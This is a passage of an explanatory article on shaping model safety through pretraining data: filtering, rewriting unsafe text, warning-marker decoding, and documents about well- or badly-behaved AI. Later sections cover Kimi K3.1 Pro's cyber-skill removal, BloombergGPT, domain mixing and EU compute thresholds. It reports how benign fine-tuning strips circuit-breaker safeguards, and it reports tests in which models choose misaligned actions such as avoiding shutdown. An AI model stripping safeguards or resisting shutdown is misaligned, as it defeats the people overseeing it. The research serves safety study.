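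The paper mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal states when it processes harmful text. At first, circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge about as well as filtering did. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. This is the paper's most useful result for an organisation that wants to fine-tune on its own documents, because it shows that even harmless training can remove a guardrail.

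The filtered models also resisted tampering for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as safeguards added after pretraining did. O'Brien and colleagues admit this is not much in absolute terms.

The researchers hoped to do better still by adding documents with false biology to the training data. This didn't help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even false text about biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

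### Rewriting unsafe text

Maini and colleagues kept most of the unsafe material but changed its form. Their models had 1.7 billion weights, and their data was about 600 billion tokens of mostly web text. A classifier scored the texts from 0 (safe) to 5. A language model rewrote texts scored 1 to 3 as lectures, podcasts and other formats that explain the context. For example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Texts scored 4 and 5 became dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why. The researchers also turned these dialogues into what they call moral education, articles about why the behaviour is wrong.

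Every model received the same kind of instruction training, including some refusals, and was then fine-tuned on school mathematics. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8 |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8 |
| Safe text and rewritten text | 33.6 |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1 |
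| The same, with moral education | 20.0 |
| The same, with warning markers | 8.4 |

Before the mathematics training, all the models looked about equally safe. A developer who tested them at that point would have seen no reason to add guardrails to the pretraining data.

For the method in the last row, the researchers inserted a special warning marker at 5 per cent of the positions in unsafe texts and never in safe ones, so the model learned to expect it when a text turns unsafe. When the model writes an answer, software keeps several possible continuations and checks how likely the marker is to come next in each. It drops the half with the highest probabilities. If four continuations have marker probabilities of 0.30, 0.20, 0.02 and 0.01, the software discards the first two, then ranks the other two by how likely their text is.

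Introducing the markers only during instruction training left the rate at about 30 per cent, so the early exposure mattered. But like an external filter, this protection depends partly on how the operator runs the model, so the 20.0 per cent figure is a better guide to what the rewritten data achieved alone.

The cost in over-refusal is less clear. The paper's introduction mentions a modest effect, while its test on 300 harmless requests found none.

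### Describing well-behaved AI systems

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied a different part of the data, the text about AI. The web contains many stories and articles about machines that deceive people or seize power, and a model might learn from these how an AI assistant behaves. Emergent misalignment may also depend on characters learned in pretraining.

The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary data and another on data without most of the text about AI. For the other two, language models wrote millions of documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the training data. Training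 each model took about 20,000 processor-hours, which would cost roughly 40,000 US dollars at the rental price the Olmo team used.

Each test question describes a situation and offers an AI two actions, one of which is misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks, and the documents did not cover their situations. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning.

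| Pretraining data | Situations covered | Situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the effect extended to situations that the documents had not described.

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, with about 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. On the covered situations, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made misaligned choices 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI. The later training therefore did not erase the difference, and it made the better model slightly worse. Tice and colleagues point out that the safety examples in this training concerned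 toxic content and dangerous requests, whereas their test concerns deception and the pursuit of power.

The model trained on text about badly behaved AI ended up better than the ordinary one, which is surprising given the table. One possible reason is that later training can correct a behaviour more easily when the model already represents it clearly.

The test is limited evidence that a model would behave well in a long task with real tools. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the questions, and each has just two options, so a model may have learned to recognise the kind of option that a good AI picks in a story.

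### Facts and habits

In all three experiments, pretraining left effects that fine-tuning didn't remove. Deleting text from the pretraining data worked for biology, but it made Maini and colleagues' model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in what the filter is meant to prevent. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, so a model that hasn't read them can't work it out. Insulting people or going along with a bad request requires no special knowledge, and a model can learn to do either from almost any text. It may even need to see harmful material to recognise what it should refuse. The team also tested models from the *Safety Pretraining* project and found that filtering out toxic text did not consistently make the models harder to tamper with.

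The explanation is plausible but doesn't fit all the evidence. Choosing to avoid shutdown is also a tendency, yet removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices from 45 to 31 per cent. Perhaps that tendency depends on a fairly small set of stories and articles, which a filter can find. Either way, a legal publisher that wants a model not to rely on repealed statutes can't achieve this by deleting them, because the model needs examples of someone noticing that a statute has been repealed.

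### When the safety data should enter

Maini and colleagues changed the data from the start of training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers asked whether starting later would work better. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, beginning with safe text only. They added the rewritten texts and refusals at the start, after 20 per cent of the tokens, after 60 per cent, or never.

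With ordinary text generation, the safest base models started after 20 or 60 per cent, and the least safe was trained only on safe text. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20 per cent gave the best protection. When the software used the warning markers to steer the answers, starting at the beginning was best, presumably because the model had longer to learn what the markers meant.

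The earlier safety data entered pretraining, the better linear probes could separate safe from harmful text. But the earliest start did not give the safest answers in ordinary use, which fits Cao and colleagues' finding that a model can recognise harm without refusing. Sam and colleagues speculate that a model learns safety more deeply once it has a basic understanding of language and the world. Starting earlier also means using more safety data in total, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of timing, although more data did not always produce a safer model.

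Tice and colleagues got most of their benefit by adding documents only in the last 10 per cent of base training. This result is more practical for an organisation that can't afford pretraining, because it could add such documents during continued pretraining of an existing base model. It is unknown whether the effect would be as strong in an instruction-tuned model, such as the one Thomson came from.

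Late removal has no such advantage. A model can learn a dangerous fact at any stage of training, so a filter has to cover every stage.

### Information in the prompt

Filtering can't stop a model from using a document that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models lacked the facts themselves but answered well when they had the abstract.

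This matters a great deal for legal and medical products, which usually rely on retrieval. If the database contains the dangerous material, a filtered model will give much less protection than its test scores suggest. However, O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool could read the document directly, so the model may add little to the danger.

Circuit breaking did make models fail these questions even when they had the abstract, so it complements filtering. No combination the researchers tested resisted every kind of tampering.

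The same gap can be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The company could give only verified users access to a database of sensitive material. A hospital's infectious disease team could then get answers that the public version can't give, without the company having to train two models.

### What a filter takes away

The people who most need dangerous information are often those who protect others from the dangers it describes. Virologists study how diseases spread, and security teams have to know how an attack works before they can block it.

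*Deep Ignorance* reports no apparent loss of general ability, but the researchers left virology and medical genomics out of their general tests because these subjects overlap with the knowledge they were trying to remove. The tests could therefore hardly have detected a loss of knowledge in these subjects, which is the loss that would matter most to a medical developer.

The loss could be considerable. The strong filter, which used only the blocklist, removed 9.36 per cent of documents in the last 50 billion tokens. Adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96 per cent, so the classifier would have kept nearly half of the documents that the strong filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and they expect better classifiers to reduce the waste.

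Sam and colleagues' results suggest that filtering also harms performance outside the filtered subject. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, the model trained only on safe text scored 6.0 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent for the one trained with rewritten texts from the start. Both scores are low because the models are tiny. Average scores over seven tests differed by only about one point, so most of the loss seems to be in factual recall. Rewriting unsafe text keeps many of the facts that deletion removes.

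Fine-tuning would presumably be a slow way for a medical developer to restore the missing knowledge, because a filtered model that resists 300 million tokens of tampering should be just as slow to learn from a virology institute's data. The developer would do better to start with an unfiltered model or rely on retrieval.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried removing dangerous training material at full scale, with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of nearly 3 trillion weights. During training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in RL. Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

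Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. The test asks a model to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, with up to three attempts at each. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5 |
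| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7 |

Removing the data doubled the share of unsolved tasks from 9.5 to 19.0 per cent, so the data did contribute to the ability. The score still rose by 47.7 points from K3, about five-sixths of the rise in the version trained on all the data. Exploiting a flaw draws on the same skills as finding and fixing one, and Moonshot had good reason to keep those skills.

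The small drop does not show that filtering pretraining data fails for hacking. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so it kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues filtered every stage, while Moonshot filtered only the later training. Filtering K3's pretraining data as well might have had a much larger effect, or general programming might have made up for the missing security data again.

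AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot as not wanting to release weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a modest aim, because that frontier includes closed models. On Moonshot's own test, the removal also lowered the model's score from above that of DeepSeek's model to below it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute was less reassuring about open models. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports tests on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Kimi was the first open-weight model to match the performance of Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed the hardest range.

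Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, for example by letting more organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review. If so, a filter strong enough to make the model useless to attackers would probably also make it a poor choice for that work.

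## Building a domain model from scratch: BloombergGPT and later comparisons

An organisation that wants to choose all of a model's pretraining data has to train the model from scratch. Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, did this in 2023. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50.6 billion weights, trained on roughly equal parts financial and general text.

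### What went into BloombergGPT

| Source | Billion tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Websites with financial content | 298 | 42.0% |
| News, apart from Bloomberg's own articles | 38 | 5.3% |
| Company filings | 14 | 2.0% |
| Press releases | 9 | 1.2% |
| Bloomberg's own news and analysis | 5 | 0.7% |
| General text | 345 | 48.7% |

Bloomberg's analysts had been collecting financial documents for forty years, but the company's own writing made up less than 1 per cent of BloombergGPT's training data. Most of the financial text came from websites. Even a large publisher's archive is small compared with the amount of text used in pretraining.

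This shortage also limited the model's training data. Other researchers' scaling estimates suggested that Bloomberg's computing budget would suit about 50 billion weights and 1.1 trillion tokens, but Wu and colleagues had only about 700 billion tokens. They could have added more general text, but they wanted financial text to make up at least half of the total.

Training BloombergGPT took about 53 days on 512 Nvidia A100 processors. Towards the end, the loss on held-out text stopped falling, so the team lowered the learning rate three times. They kept the version trained on 569 billion tokens, about 80 per cent of the data. The run took 2.36 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. *FinGPT* (2023) estimates the run's cost at 2.67 million US dollars for 650,000 processor-hours. The estimate excludes staff, trial runs and the cost of collecting the documents.

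### Results at launch

Wu and colleagues tested BloombergGPT on five public financial tasks, 12 internal ones and a range of general tests. They compared it mainly with the open models GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM. BloombergGPT did much better than these models on the financial tasks and about as well or better on the general ones.

It is hard to say how much of this success came from the financial text. Training BloombergGPT took three times as much computation as training GPT-NeoX and about one and a half times as much as training OPT. BLOOM took more than twice as much as BloombergGPT, but only a third of its data was English. The fairest comparison would have been with a second Bloomberg model trained the same way on general text alone, which would have cost millions more.

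BloombergGPT's lead over general models did not last. Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 beat it on most of the public financial tasks they compared. A bank could get better answers on those tasks by paying for access to a general model.

### What the money bought

Building a model from scratch gave Bloomberg some things that fine-tuning can't, including its own tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. It can treat a common phrase as one token and always splits numbers into single digits, which the team hoped would help with arithmetic. An early version of the financial data came to 412 billion tokens with this tokenizer and 451 billion with BLOOM's, so the model could fit about 9 per cent more financial text into a prompt of the same length. However, the team trained the tokenizer on a general dataset, so a financial vocabulary is unlikely to explain much of the saving.

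Bloomberg also knew what was in its financial data. Every document was dated between March 2007 and July 2022, and the company had tracked where each one came from and its rights to use it. It knew less about the general-purpose half of the training data, which included 21 billion tokens from Books3, a collection of books that others had copied without permission. A developer who trains a model from scratch can choose the data, but still has to check any datasets that other people compiled.

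Finally, no supplier could change the model, withdraw it or raise its price.

### Why few firms followed

Financial information dates quickly. *FinGPT* points out that a model like BloombergGPT can soon need retraining, which is expensive.

Many fields also have too little text to train a model from scratch. *Towards EnergyGPT* (Chebbi and Kolade, 2025) says that this takes more than 100 billion tokens of domain text and costs too much for most organisations. Fitila Technologies, the energy AI company behind the paper, collected 40,000 scientific papers, which came to about 1.8 billion tokens. It then searched some 94 million documents in a public dataset and found only 133,000 about energy, which added 0.34 billion tokens.

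They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B instead. Both the fully fine-tuned version and a LoRA version beat the original on most of the energy tests, and the LoRA version cost much less to train.

### Mixing domain text into pretraining

In 2026 researchers tested whether it helps to include specialised text in pretraining. They pretrained models with 1 billion weights on 200 billion tokens. They used only general text for some models. For others, between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the tokens came from a specialised field (chemistry, mathematical proofs or music written in symbols). They then fine-tuned all the models on the specialised text and stopped each run when the loss on held-out text was lowest.

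Each field had only about 300 million tokens, so the models read the same documents many times. The number of passes during pretraining is

$$E = \frac{T\,\delta}{|D|}$$

where $T$ is the total number of pretraining tokens, $\delta$ is the share from the specialised field and $|D|$ is the size of the specialised dataset. At 5 per cent, this gives 200 billion × 0.05 / 300 million, or about 33 passes.

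Mixing in specialised text early in training helped in every field. The table compares the results after fine-tuning. The last column shows how much of the difference between models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights disappeared when the smaller one was trained this way.

| Field | Reduction in loss | Pretraining tokens saved | Gap to larger model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 43% | 81% |
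| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 36% | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 29% | 23% |

The smaller model outperformed the larger one on mathematical proofs. Accuracy rose by up to 6 percentage points on a mathematics test and up to 4 on a test of music theory, although the reductions in loss look small. The models with early exposure also forgot less of the general text during fine-tuning, because they had less left to learn.

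### How often a model can reread the same text

A model trained too many times on a small dataset starts to memorise it, so its loss on those documents keeps falling while its loss on new documents from the same field rises. In ordinary fine-tuning, this happened after about five passes. The models tolerated far more repetition during pretraining, probably because most of the text between passes was general. A model that had already been trained on the music data 33 times still overfitted less during fine-tuning than one that was new to it.

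The researchers described the loss on new domain text as the sum of two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{test}}(T) = \underbrace{A\,T^{b} + C}_{\text{training loss}} + \underbrace{G\,T^{g}}_{\text{overfitting}}$$

The exponent $b$ is negative, so the first part falls as training continues. The exponent $g$ lies between 0 and 1, so the second part grows, but more and more slowly. The constants depend on the share of domain text. At first, training loss falls faster than overfitting grows, but with enough repetition this reverses.

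The researchers used runs with at most 5 per cent music to predict, correctly, that a model with 10 per cent would start to get worse at about 70 billion tokens, or 23 passes. They also predicted that a 2 per cent share would overtake a 5 per cent share at about 280 billion tokens. A longer training run therefore needs a smaller share of domain text.

Very small collections need a different schedule. With only 30 million tokens of music, early mixing eventually did more harm than good. Pretraining on general text for 180 billion tokens, then making music 1 per cent of the last 20 billion, worked better. With 3 million tokens of music, even this schedule caused too much overfitting. It repeated the smaller dataset about 67 times, so a firm with so little text might do better to rewrite it in many forms, as EntiGraph does.

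Early mixing also helps more when the field is far from ordinary web text. The researchers tested this with English-to-Japanese translation. Adding translated pairs early reduced the final loss by about 2 per cent when 10 per cent of the single-language pretraining text was Japanese, and by about 5 per cent when only 0.1 per cent was. A legal publisher might therefore gain less from early mixing than a music company, because the web already contains many statutes and judgments.

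### Is a small specialised model cheaper in the long run?

A model with 1 billion weights costs less to run than one with 3 billion. The researchers estimated that pretraining the smaller model with domain text would pay for itself after about 1 trillion tokens of use, compared with fine-tuning the larger one. A service that handles 1 billion tokens a day would take almost three years to break even, and by then both models would probably be out of date. At 100 billion tokens a day, it would take ten days.

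But the comparison leaves out the main advantage of starting with somebody else's model. Both models in the experiment were pretrained on just 200 billion tokens, while a firm can download an open model pretrained on many trillions without paying for that training. The experiment did not test whether the benefit of early mixing outweighs so much extra pretraining. The researchers also work for a company that prepares training data, so they have a commercial interest in early use of domain text.

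Still, the finding is useful to an organisation that trains small models for very heavy use, or one that can persuade a model developer to include its documents in pretraining. An organisation that starts from a finished model can't change the pretraining and can only mix domain and general text in later training. In this experiment, replacing 10 or 20 per cent of the fine-tuning data with general text slowed overfitting but didn't make up for the lack of early exposure to domain text.

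### Mixed text or domain text alone

Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) looked more closely at that mixture in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*. They pretrained models with 70 million to 1 billion weights on 128 billion tokens each, switching some partway through to a mixture of specialised and web text. In a separate comparison with the two smallest sizes, they switched other models later to specialised text alone. They then fine-tuned the models on a related task.

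These are the losses for the models with 160 million weights, where lower is better:

| Training before fine-tuning | Code: task | Code: web text | Mathematics: task | Mathematics: web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 2.314 | 5.254 | 1.163 | 5.308 |
| Mixed with web text | 2.134 | 5.079 | 1.114 | 5.230 |
| Switch to specialised text alone | 2.219 | 5.369 | 1.159 | 5.326 |

The mixture was better for both the task and general text, with less code: about 23 billion tokens, compared with 45 billion for the models that switched to code alone. However, the mixture introduced code after 12.6 billion tokens, while the complete switch came after 83 billion. The difference could come from the general text, the earlier start or both.

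A second experiment, using code, varied the start time and the share separately. An 80 per cent share of code gave the best results when the mixture started early, but was much worse than 10 per cent when it started after 105 billion tokens. Developers therefore can't compensate for adding a field late by using a larger share of it. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model becomes less able to adapt as pretraining goes on.

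This is a reason to keep plenty of general text when continuing to pretrain a finished model. Only about a third of Thomson's mixture was general text, a small share for a late stage of training, but its developers then reversed most of the change through model merging. It is unknown whether the best proportions are the same for a model hundreds of times larger.

The kind of text also matters. In the models with 1 billion weights, adding code reduced the loss on a programming task from 2.174 to 1.888. Adding general instructions had almost no effect on any task, so a broad mixture of instructions probably won't prepare a law firm's model for contracts.

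### Continuing from a model or starting again

These experiments leave open whether a firm with a moderate budget should continue training someone else's model or train a new one from scratch on its own text. Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, compared the two approaches directly. They collected 18.5 billion tokens of text that developers write about their code, such as bug reports and Stack Overflow questions, and removed the code.

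They continued pretraining 16 existing models on this text and trained new versions of 12 of them from scratch, with up to 3.2 billion weights. One comparison trained every model on 3.3 billion tokens, while another used the same amount of computation for every model, so smaller models trained on more tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on 20 software-related tasks, such as deciding whether a report describes a bug.

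The table gives the average scores on these tasks after 3.3 billion tokens.

| Model | Original | Continued pretraining | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 62.6 | 69.6 | 21.1 |
| RoBERTa base | 71.1 | 72.9 | 70.5 |
| GPT-2 small | 73.4 | 73.8 | 71.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.6 | 74.4 | 66.5 |
| Average of 12 models | 71.0 | 72.6 | 61.6 |

Starting from scratch was clearly worse than continued pretraining. It also lowered general language test scores by 9.8 points, while continued pretraining left the average for all 16 models unchanged.

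The average exaggerates the difference, though. The versions of BERT large and RoBERTa large trained from scratch scored about 21, which suggests that their training largely failed. Without those two models, the average loss from training a new model was 3.5 points rather than 9.4. Peña and Herbold also used the same maximum learning rate, 1 × 10⁻⁵, for both methods, which is cautious for adapting a model but very low for training a new one. The experiment with music and chemistry used a rate 40 times as high for pretraining.

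With more text, small models trained from scratch could compete with those given continued pretraining. In the equal-computation comparison, RoBERTa base, which has 125 million weights, was trained on 11.7 billion tokens. The version trained from scratch scored 73.3, against 73.5 for continued pretraining. The paper also cites PubMedBERT, a medical model from 2021 that did better than models adapted from general ones because so much medical text was available. Models of this size are tiny by current standards, so training one from scratch is realistic mainly for narrow tasks such as sorting documents.

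Perhaps more surprisingly, continued pretraining added little. Only two of the changes it produced were consistent enough across the software tasks to count as decisive. The newer general models gained little or got worse. The original models' training data probably already included many of the same websites, the same problem that medical models had with public papers. StarCoder2 7B improved from 68.0 to 75.3 because it was trained mostly on code and had more to learn about ordinary prose.

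An organisation that has only a finished model should therefore test it unchanged, then fine-tune it on the task, and try continued pretraining only if the model still falls short. Continued pretraining is easier to justify for private documents than for public ones. Peña and Herbold ran each experiment only once. They also took every score after fine-tuning, so the results provide little evidence about a model that answers questions directly.

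### Counting the operations

The saving from starting with an existing model is easiest to see in arithmetic operations. A common estimate is

$$C \approx 6\,N\,D$$

where $N$ is the number of weights that the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Each weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and four more when the software works out how to change the weights.

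Thomson uses only about 17 billion of its 397 billion weights for each token, so its continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens took about 6 × 17 billion × 200 billion, or 2.0 × 10²², operations. The table shows the operations needed to pretrain a model of the same shape on two plausible amounts of text (the 5.9 trillion tokens used for Olmo 3 and the 36 trillion that Alibaba reported for its earlier Qwen3 models). This allows a rough comparison without Alibaba's full training total for the starting model.

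| Training | Tokens | Operations | Compared with Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson's continued pretraining | 200 billion | 2.0 × 10²² | 1 |
| From scratch, as much text as Olmo 3 | 5.9 trillion | 6.0 × 10²³ | 30 |
| From scratch, as much text as Qwen3 | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 180 |

BloombergGPT took about 12 times as many operations as Thomson's continued pretraining, even though it is a much weaker model by today's standards.

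Chen and colleagues at Thomson Reuters publish a much higher figure. They multiply the number of processors by the running time, the processors' maximum speed and an estimate of how fully the training used them:

$$C = N_{\mathrm{proc}} \times L \times H \times U$$

For continued pretraining, they used 128 processors for 1,021,968 seconds. Each processor has a maximum speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and they put the utilisation $U$ at 85 per cent. This gives 2.5 × 10²³ operations, about 12 times the estimate from weights and tokens. The later stages bring their total to 4.6 × 10²³.

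The difference most likely comes from the 85 per cent figure. If the training needed only 2.0 × 10²² operations, the processors did useful arithmetic at about 7 per cent of their maximum speed, compared with about a third for BloombergGPT's. They may have spent much of the time moving data. The published figure is therefore a better measure of the hardware that Thomson's developers occupied than of the arithmetic the training needed.

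### When a modifier becomes a provider in the European Union

The choice of method affects a company's legal duties in the EU. The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on these duties if the modification uses more than one-third of the computation that went into the original model. The duties then apply only to the modification.

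If the company can't know or estimate the original figure, it uses a fixed limit instead. For most models this is one-third of 10²³ operations, or 3.3 × 10²². For models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, it is one-third of 10²⁵. The Commission can revise these limits, so a company should check the current text before training.

Here is how Thomson would fare under different assumptions:

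| Original training | Limit | Continued pretraining, from weights and tokens (2.0 × 10²²) | Published total (4.6 × 10²³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| 5.9 trillion tokens | 2.0 × 10²³ | Below | Above |
| Unknown, fixed limit | 3.3 × 10²² | Below | Above |

The last column of the second row is misleading because it compares a hardware-based figure for Thomson with a limit derived from weights and tokens. When both are calculated by the same method, the ratio is well below one-third. Even if the later stages tripled the total for continued pretraining, that total would be about 10 per cent of the smaller estimate for the original model and under 2 per cent of the larger.

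It is less clear whether the total compute stays below the fixed limit. Continued pretraining alone does, when estimated from the number of weights and tokens, but reinforcement learning took even more processor time and could push the total over. A company in this position has good reason to look for a defensible estimate of the compute used in the original training.

Most organisations will never come near any of these limits. Snowdon's value training took 5.1 × 10²⁰ operations by the hardware method, about one sixty-fifth of the fixed limit. One pass of full fine-tuning on EnergyGPT's data would take about 1 × 10²⁰ operations. Chen and colleagues also note that Thomson is far below 10²⁵ operations, the separate threshold for systemic risk.

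### What a fine-tuner inherits

A company that doesn't have a provider's duties still depends on the original provider's work. Chen and colleagues say they have no control over the data Alibaba used to train the open-weight model they started from. They checked the licences of their own training data, but those checks can't show whether Alibaba had the right to use all of its data.

The same gap affects testing, because Thomson's developers could remove test questions from their own text but not from Qwen's earlier training data. If Qwen had memorised some answers, both models' scores could be too high. The difference between them would still be informative, but a comparison with an unrelated model would be less reliable. Peña and Herbold give the same warning about the original models in their study.

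Biases are harder to check for than test questions because nobody has a full list of biases. Snowdon's developers could correct evasive answers about China because they knew to look for them. A preference for one country's legal concepts, or a tendency to treat an old medical guideline as current, might go unnoticed until a customer complained. The pretraining experiments with safety data suggest that some of these biases may also remain after later training.

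Chen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it a small risk, since the research is exploratory and an open-weight developer has little reason to make useful behaviour hard to change. This reasoning addresses deliberate obstruction but not unintended biases. They also argue that the link to the original model will matter less after several generations of their own training. That may be true of the model's abilities, but each generation would still start from weights shaped by data that Thomson Reuters has never seen.

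The original developer has also already chosen the tokenizer and the architecture. If a firm's documents contain many chemical formulas or are written in a rare language, the tokenizer may break the text into many small pieces, which makes every request slower and more expensive. Changing the tokenizer means retraining at least part of the model.

The licence may also restrict commercial use, require a particular name or limit what the company can release. A downloaded copy keeps working if the supplier abandons the model, but the supplier doesn't have to publish the weights of its next one. Customers or governments may object to the model's country of origin, however well the fine-tuned version behaves.

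A firm's own domain data gives it some independence from suppliers if it has the right to use that data. In September 2026 a US appeals court ruled that ROSS Intelligence's use of Westlaw case summaries to train a rival legal search tool was not fair use. However, the court distinguished the tool from generative AI, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026).

A firm can reuse its documents, tests and training code with a different starting model, but not its fine-tuned weights. If it keeps the reusable parts in good order, it can change suppliers by doing another training run and a new round of safety tests.
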